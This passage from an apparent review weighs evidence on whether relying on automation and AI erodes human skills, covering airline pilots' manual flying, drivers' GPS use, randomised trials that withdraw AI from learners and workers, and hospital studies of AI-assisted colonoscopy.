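| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Comparing short-haul captains with long-haul first officers helps to separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and experience. The captains are older and left flight school longer ago, but they land about seven times as often.

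Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, so the pilot had to fly by hand along the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Cockpit instruments show deviation from each beam in units called dots, and licensing rules allow one dot.

Between 1,000 and 270 feet, while still in cloud, long-haul pilots typically strayed about twice as far as short-haul pilots, by about 0.29 dots compared with 0.15. Both numbers are averages of the group figures in *Stirring the Pot*. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

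Both averages are well inside the limit, but some individual pilots went beyond it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, apparently in the first round of the same project. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed more than one dot at some point. The first officers had also practised manual flying in their recent simulator training, while the captains' sessions had focused more on decisions, so the number of landings may not explain the whole gap.

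The long-haul pilots also moved the sidestick more and tilted it in two directions at once more often, although pilots who moved it in one direction at a time generally stayed closer to the path. Haslbeck and colleagues could not say how much of this came from lack of practice and how much from the aircraft. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the A340, which is more than four times as heavy and lands faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers expected pilots to fly both with similar precision. But no pilot flew both in the experiment, so the aircraft is the main alternative explanation for the difference in precision.

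The 2016 experiment also did not isolate the effect of automation, which the paper's subtitle blames. Both fleets are highly automated, and the experiment compared pilots who land often with pilots who land seldom. Long flights would reduce the number of landings even if no aircraft had an autopilot. The results support the narrower claim that precise hand-flying depends on recent practice. Veillette (1995) came closer to testing the effect of automation. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, that study found that pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand than pilots used to conventional ones.

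### Whether the pilot studies conflict

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skill mostly survives, and Haslbeck and Hoermann that it erodes. The results differ mainly because Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots could keep the aircraft within broad operational limits, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely they could follow a line. A long-haul pilot who is typically 0.29 dots off the beam is flying less precisely than a short-haul colleague, but would not have counted as making an error in Casner and colleagues' 747 study, where the needle had to reach the end of its scale.

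The two studies also made different comparisons. The 747 study had no group of pilots with plenty of recent hand-flying, so it could not have shown the gap that Haslbeck and Hoermann found. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and performance on the arrival and approach, but with 16 pilots and so little variation in practice, they could easily have missed one. They describe the pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty and recommend more practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test navigation or diagnosis, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that those skills fade more than hand-flying.

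Gillen tested thirty US airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and compared their flying with the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their flying fell below that standard on all five manoeuvres. Every airline pilot has met the standard at some point, so this is better evidence of a real loss of skill than a comparison between groups. However, part of the shortfall may be because the pilots flew the manoeuvres without a briefing, whereas pilots usually prepare for a licensing test.

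### Which skills fade first, and how fast

In both the 747 study and the 1971 experiment, pilots kept their control skills longer than their ability to follow procedures and keep track of the flight. This also fits the research on model aircraft and step-by-step procedures that de Winter and colleagues reviewed. The two studies match partly because they emphasize the same thing, since Casner and colleagues set out to test the pattern that Mengelkoch and colleagues had found. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) still cites research from the 1970s to support the point that flying skills decay at different rates.

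The speed of skill loss is much less certain. Mengelkoch and colleagues found a clear loss of cognitive skill after four months, but those pilots had stopped flying completely, and the experiment did not follow them month by month. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on only one day, as did Haslbeck and Hoermann, so neither team could calculate a rate of decay.

If the 126 pilots' precision had declined steadily from flight school onwards, years since flight school should have predicted it well, but landings in the past month predicted it better. Ebbatson (2009) also found that flying in the weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours. These findings indirectly suggest that hand-flying skill settles at a level set by current practice. Pilots who fly by hand regularly might keep the skill for decades, while those who stop could become less precise within months. If so, an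 employer would learn more from how much a worker has practised recently than from how many years the worker has had the machine.

### Drivers and satellite navigation

Drivers who follow turn-by-turn directions no longer have to keep track of where they are and what comes next, which is much the same work that the 747 pilots found hardest. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young adults who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each one's lifetime hours of satellite navigation (GPS) use, and used questionnaires to measure how often the drivers relied on it and how dependent on it they felt.

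The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without an aid. In one, 12 paths led out from a central platform surrounded by mountains, pyramids and other landmarks. The computer showed neighbouring paths in pairs, and one path in each pair led to an object. Drivers could learn where each object was relative to the landmarks, or learn a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The experimenters then paired the paths differently, so a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. Drivers who had learned the locations could still find the objects, but those who had learned responses tended to go wrong. After the other maze, the drivers drew a map and described which landmarks they had noticed and how they had found their way.

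Drivers who had used GPS for more hours over their lifetime did slightly worse on the first test with new pairs (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 such correlations, from three measures of GPS use and 11 of navigation. Nine were statistically significant, and in all nine, more GPS use went with worse navigation. The other 24 showed no clear effect. Chance would normally produce fewer than nine significant results, though many of the measures overlap.

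About three years later, 13 of the drivers were retested. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second test with new pairs (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52), after adjustment for their earlier scores and earlier GPS use. The first test with new pairs showed no link (0.05). The retest is better evidence than the first comparison because it follows changes in the same people. But the researchers had not planned it, and many of the original drivers had moved away or could not be reached. With so few people, the margin of error on the −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

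### Whether poor navigators simply use the aid more

People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more because they need it, which could explain the link between GPS use and worse spatial memory. To check this, Dahmani and Bohbot asked drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings had almost no correlation with lifetime GPS hours (0.07) or with how often drivers relied on GPS (−0.01). Drivers who felt dependent on GPS did rate themselves lower (−0.58), and the researchers adjusted for this. They concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline in spatial memory.

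The check is limited because it works only if people know how well they navigate. In this study, self-ratings had no significant link with performance in the eight-path maze. In the 12-path maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse when the pairs changed. A driver with poor spatial memory might therefore use GPS heavily without reporting a poor sense of direction. At the retest, the margin of error on the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the correlation could have been strongly negative, strongly positive or absent.

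In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) tested the link in a larger sample of 249 people, across two studies whose plans they had registered in advance. People who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a new place, rated their sense of direction lower and felt more anxious about finding their way. Topete and colleagues point out that poor navigation could be both a cause and an effect of depending on GPS. Someone who lacks confidence may use the aid, get less practice and become less able to manage without it.

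They also found that people used GPS less in places they knew, and most often used it for travel times and traffic. An hour of checking traffic on a familiar road probably takes away little navigation practice, so total hours of GPS use are only a rough measure of how much practice a driver has missed.

Topete and colleagues describe a study by Ishikawa (2019) that controlled for ability more directly. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, after allowing for their self-rated sense of direction and for spatial aptitudes such as mentally rotating objects. Poor ability alone is therefore a less likely explanation for the link. But the navigation test had only three trials, so the individual scores were not very reliable.

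### What the pooled studies add

In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined results from 18. They separated what people knew about an environment, how well they found their way through it, and how they rated their own sense of direction.

| Outcome | Average correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
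| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

The wayfinding result is weak evidence that GPS does no harm to the skill that matters most in practice. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using the aid, so they measured how well a person and a GPS device find the way together. They don't show how people manage when the device fails. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a harm as large as the one found for environmental knowledge.

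The remaining experiment, by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), tested this more directly. Participants used GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months. The researchers tested their wayfinding before and after and found no significant effect. Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias, and the exposure was small compared with years of daily driving.

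The result for environmental knowledge combines two kinds of evidence. In six experiments, researchers had some people use GPS while exploring a place and then tested what they had learned about it. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found no difference, and two found that GPS users did better on some measure, although in one of those they could use the device during the test. The other five studies related people's own GPS use to their scores, and all five found that people who used GPS more scored lower. The link is therefore most consistent in studies where people chose how much to use GPS, but in those studies it could arise because poor navigators use GPS more.

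Even the experiments that found harm do not show a loss of ability. A visitor who follows GPS through a town and cannot draw a map of it afterwards has failed to learn that town, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The visitor may still be able to learn the next town without GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot tested the more worrying possibility, that heavy GPS users lose this ability, by giving them new mazes to learn unaided, but few other studies have done so.

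Other results are more reassuring. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which relying on GPS had no apparent effect on people's ability to find their way. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. The researchers suggest that confidence, rather than ability, may determine how much older people use GPS. They also suggest that these drivers may have formed their navigation skills before GPS became common. If so, the finding may not hold for people who have had GPS since they learned to drive.

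### Whether years of use caused the loss

The evidence that long use of aids causes skill loss is stronger for pilots than for drivers. Drivers choose how much to use GPS, and some may use it more because they already navigate poorly. An airline pilot's fleet depends largely on career stage, and there is no obvious reason why pilots with poor manual skills would end up on long-haul routes. Recent practice also predicted precision better than total experience did, as one would expect if practice maintains the skill. It is uncertain how much of the skill gap comes from long-haul aircraft being heavier, and how much of the lack of practice comes from automation rather than long flights.

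Navigation and diagnosis seem to be the skills most at risk, but the evidence that years of automation caused the loss is weaker for them. It comes mainly from 16 pilots with no earlier scores and from drivers who may have differed from one another before they bought the device. Researchers could get better evidence without asking anyone to give up automation. Pilots often move from short-haul to long-haul flying as their careers advance, so an airline could test the same pilots in the same simulator before the move and a year after it, on navigation and failed instruments as well as hand-flying. Testing them again when they return to short-haul flying would show whether the lost skill comes back.

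## Randomised trials that take the AI away

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of the GPS studies because researchers assign the AI at random, which makes the groups similar on average in ability, motivation and everything else. Both groups do some work, and then everyone takes the same test without AI, because the AI group's scores during the work reflect the person and the AI together. If the groups' test scores differ by more than chance would explain, having the AI during the work caused the difference.

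Records of everyday AI use cannot replace trials that take the AI away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that these records capture tasks, conversations and outputs, but not whether users become more able to do the work alone. Controlled studies measure this more directly, though in narrower groups of people.

The comparison group in these trials usually practises by hand during the session, so its members improve. A lower score in the AI group may therefore mean that people learned less, without losing anything they already knew.

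### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The largest classroom trial took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students either one of two chatbots built on GPT-4 or no chatbot (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, and students worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail.

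The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor supplied with the correct solution, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

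| Condition during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the researchers' estimated effect. Compared with the textbook group, practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the guided group scored about the same. The 17% drop is about five marks out of 100, and the margin of error puts it between roughly 3% and 30%.

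When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They found little sign that its errors had taught students bad methods. Students did much worse in practice on the problems that the chatbot tended to get wrong, but their exam scores on the matching problems were hardly any lower. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students' most common message was a request for the answer. If this explanation is right, a more accurate chatbot would not fix the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

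The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. Weaker students had gained most during practice, which narrowed the gap with stronger students, but the gap returned on the exam. A manager who saw only the assisted work would have misjudged who could work without the AI.

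### Software engineers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

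The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second, so the AI group scored lower despite covering more of the material.

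The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because people usually take over from a coding agent when the code is wrong. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says that people in this position are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing them.

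Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How engineers used the assistant | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
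| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The engineers who asked for explanations did about as well as or better than those without AI, and took no longer. But they chose how to work, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. With only two to seven people in each group, the scores are only a rough guide to which habits protect learning.

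Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, though Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. At every level of experience, engineers with AI scored lower on average than those without it, so knowing how to program did not make up for letting the AI do the part that was new to them.

*Brainrot* (2026) describes a larger trial with broadly similar results, in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better on the tasks but worse on technical questions about the new skills. They were also worse at recognising the AI's limitations and more confident in it. Shen and Tamkin, describing what appears to be the same trial, report that the consultants' extra ability did not last once they lost access to the AI.

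### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse at fractions after about fifteen minutes with an AI, which is too short a time to forget how to multiply them. They recruited 1,222 American adults online across three experiments. In each, one group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments the instructions stressed that wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

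| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, 43 people left the comparison group and six left the AI group, so more weak performers remained among those who had used AI. The second experiment screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solving between the groups was then 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people give up more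 after using AI therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, which had 168 people after exclusions.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Part of this difference probably reflects differences between the people who chose each kind of help. People in the AI group who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although neither had help. The groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems.

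Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also note that people miss out on practice when they use the AI. Both could matter in a takeover. For example, someone who has just watched an AI finish ten jobs in seconds may be slow to settle into doing the eleventh by hand. But participants in the fraction experiments were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, and people at work usually have stronger reasons to keep trying. Nobody retested the participants, so the effect may have worn off within the hour.

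In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied how much it cost people to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when it cost less. Those who had asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated how well they would do without it. People who tried harder to solve the puzzles themselves improved more. Because people chose whether to ask, the result for those who asked is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

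Participants in online trials can also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help. If some used it anyway, the measured gap could be too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

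### Trials in which the gains lasted

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, avoided much of this problem by bringing 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into supervised computer rooms. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. One group could use ChatGPT or any other AI, while the other could not. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 204 students returned about a week later to take a different test and write another essay, again without AI.

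Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's 56.3% on the first test and 5.1 points above its 49.5% a week later. The uncertainty range for the later gap is roughly 1 to 10 points. Their unaided essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Some of the advantage on the first test may have come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain at most about a third of that advantage.

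These students had an ordinary chatbot, like the Turkish students who did worse. Contractor and Reyes attribute the better result to how students used it. They used the chat records to class 49% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but this advantage was gone a week later. Those who worked with it kept more of their gain on the test, although these estimates are imprecise because the groups were small.

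The time limit probably helped too. Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At work, people often use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies to learning per unit of time, so total learning could still fall if people spend less time on each task.

They also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. For the Turkish students with the open chatbot, the effect was −0.19. Many of the gains came from systems that coached students, while the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for them. The average is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect in offices, where employers mostly buy it to get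 work done.

Delayed tests are still rare. Contractor and Reyes cite two other trials that found lasting gains, one in writing cover letters after 24 hours and one in modifying code after a week. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found a lasting loss among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI.

Working adults can also use AI for a task without doing worse when it is taken away. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45 to work out what was wrong at an imaginary business and reply to an email from the boss. AI greatly improved the replies, especially those from people with less education. Everyone then had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with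 less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, a small part of the 1.24 they had gained while using it. People who had relied heavily on the AI did much better in the follow-up if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

Both parts of the task affected people's pay, which may be why they stayed attentive. But the follow-up was about the same business problem they had just worked on, so it showed whether they understood the reply they had sent, but not whether they could solve a new problem alone.

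### Support agents during outages

The best evidence that workers keep what they learn from an AI comes from a workplace study. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and Cruces and colleagues put the gain at 30% or more for new or less skilled agents. The researchers used outages of the AI to see how agents managed without it. Tsipursky (2026) explains in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that agents who had used the AI kept some of their higher productivity during the outages. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

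An outage forces a real takeover, which none of the classroom trials tested. But the study covers one kind of work at one firm and did not assign the AI at random, so Tsipursky treats the evidence from outages as suggestive. The agents also had an easier takeover than most because they had been practising the job all day. They conducted the conversations, decided whether to use each suggestion and saw how the customer reacted. Tsipursky suggests this feedback may explain why they learned when students who copied answers did not. If so, the result gives little reassurance about an AI that handles the whole conversation and passes on only the cases it cannot solve.

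### Learning a skill and keeping one

Most of these trials measure how well people learn something new, so they are more relevant to never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than to deskilling (losing one). The students were learning mathematics, the engineers a new library and the consultants data science. The support agents who gained most were also beginners. Liu and colleagues tested skills that adults already had, but the session was so short that their result is more likely to reflect effort and missed practice than loss of skill. None of these trials randomly assigned experienced workers to use an AI for months and then tested them without it on work they used to do well.

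*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports only limited field evidence that using AI weakens skills people already have. The evidence is mainly one disputed observational study, in which doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using it, along with research on pilots and some small or correlational studies. The paper also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. Generative AI may have a different effect because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues consider this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

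An employer therefore cannot use the 17% drop among Turkish students, or the 17-point gap among software engineers, to estimate how fast senior staff will decline. But never-skilling can affect senior staff too, because tools and methods keep changing. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's engineers had at least seven years' experience, yet those who used AI still learned less about the new library. An expert who learns every new system this way could stay excellent at older systems but be unable to repair newer ones.

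## Hospital studies of colonoscopy and radiology

Hospitals come closest to providing the evidence missing from the randomised trials. Experienced doctors there have used AI for months on work they already knew well, and hospitals record their results with and without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it.

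The doctor looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI draws a box on the camera's picture around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so the degree of automation is low. A doctor who loses the AI must search alone again.

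### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the AI.

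| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall does not seem to have involved the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found six cancers before they began using AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that the doctors were mainly missing smaller adenomas.

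### Patients, workload and effort

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and still found a fall in the detection rate. They could adjust less well for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

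The centres also got busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or rushed. But the count probably overstates the extra work, because it covers only diagnostic colonoscopies and not the screening that had stopped.

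Doctors who hurried would probably have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but the records did not include inspection time. The doctors also knew when the AI was off, so they may have put less effort into those examinations without having become worse at spotting adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. If the doctors had got worse only when working alone, their rate with AI should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, although after adjustment the difference from the earlier period could be due to chance. So something may have lowered detection in all the later examinations, such as a change in the patients or the pace of work, or a general drop in the doctors' attention that the AI only partly made up for.

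Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at the examinations without AI that were used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average on their own, which could explain this difference between centres. It would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for all four centres happened to be unusually high that autumn.

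### Lost skill or lower vigilance

Even if the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is probably not why. In the three months after the AI arrived, the doctors did 648 of the study's colonoscopies without it, about four-fifths as many as before. So they were still getting regular practice at the unaided task, unlike the long-haul pilots.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that experienced doctors' skills would not drift much in such a short time. They use this argument to rule out other causes, but it also counts against deskilling. Their own explanation is closer to lower vigilance. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI support may become less motivated, focused and responsible without it.

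An experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) gives this some support. People watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over less of the picture when AI was marking polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov infer that doctors start waiting for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. To explain the Polish result, this habit would have to carry over to examinations without AI, which the eye-tracking experiment did not test.

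van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a less worrying interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor with AI might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong, and that they should track performance with and without AI separately. The Polish records did not show where the doctors' attention went, and the 25.3% rate with AI gives little sign that the change improved detection.

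Lower vigilance could harm patients even if the AI never fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that AI does little to improve the detection of serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see and can also lead to cancer. Doctors are still mostly on their own in finding these polyps while the AI is on. Budzyń and colleagues left the main type of serrated polyp out of their detection rate. They agree in their reply that the loss might be larger for these polyps, and say that their study generates hypotheses that proper trials need to confirm.

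### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed colonoscopies at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics to form two groups of 2,356, one examined with AI and one without. They tracked detection using a running total that rises when doctors do better than expected and falls when they do worse.

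Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived kept improving in examinations without it, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also noted that the study covered one centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI on its research team. The editorial wrongly places the fall in the Polish study mainly among less experienced doctors, as all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

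Doctors could lose skill over three years, but they could also improve for other reasons, such as new equipment or more experience. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so its results can't show whether the doctors would have improved faster without it.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The doctors also found more large adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

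The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers were large, averaging about 2 cm across, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked them because of the AI. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens their main result. If the group without AI contained more people with cancer, it may also have contained more people with adenomas, which would have kept the unaided detection rate up.

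### Taking the AI away in Norway

A Norwegian trial tested 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than an adenoma, because confirming an adenoma requires a laboratory result.

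| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%.

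Pedersen and colleagues think the main difference from the Polish study is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI lowers vigilance only while people are used to having it, the effect would wear off once they stopped using it, and both results could be right. This would be reassuring for a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but less so for one facing an outage, when doctors would still be used to having AI, as the Polish doctors were.

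The Norwegian results have other possible explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some participants found its alerts annoying. If the doctors largely ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in how well doctors found the smallest ones.

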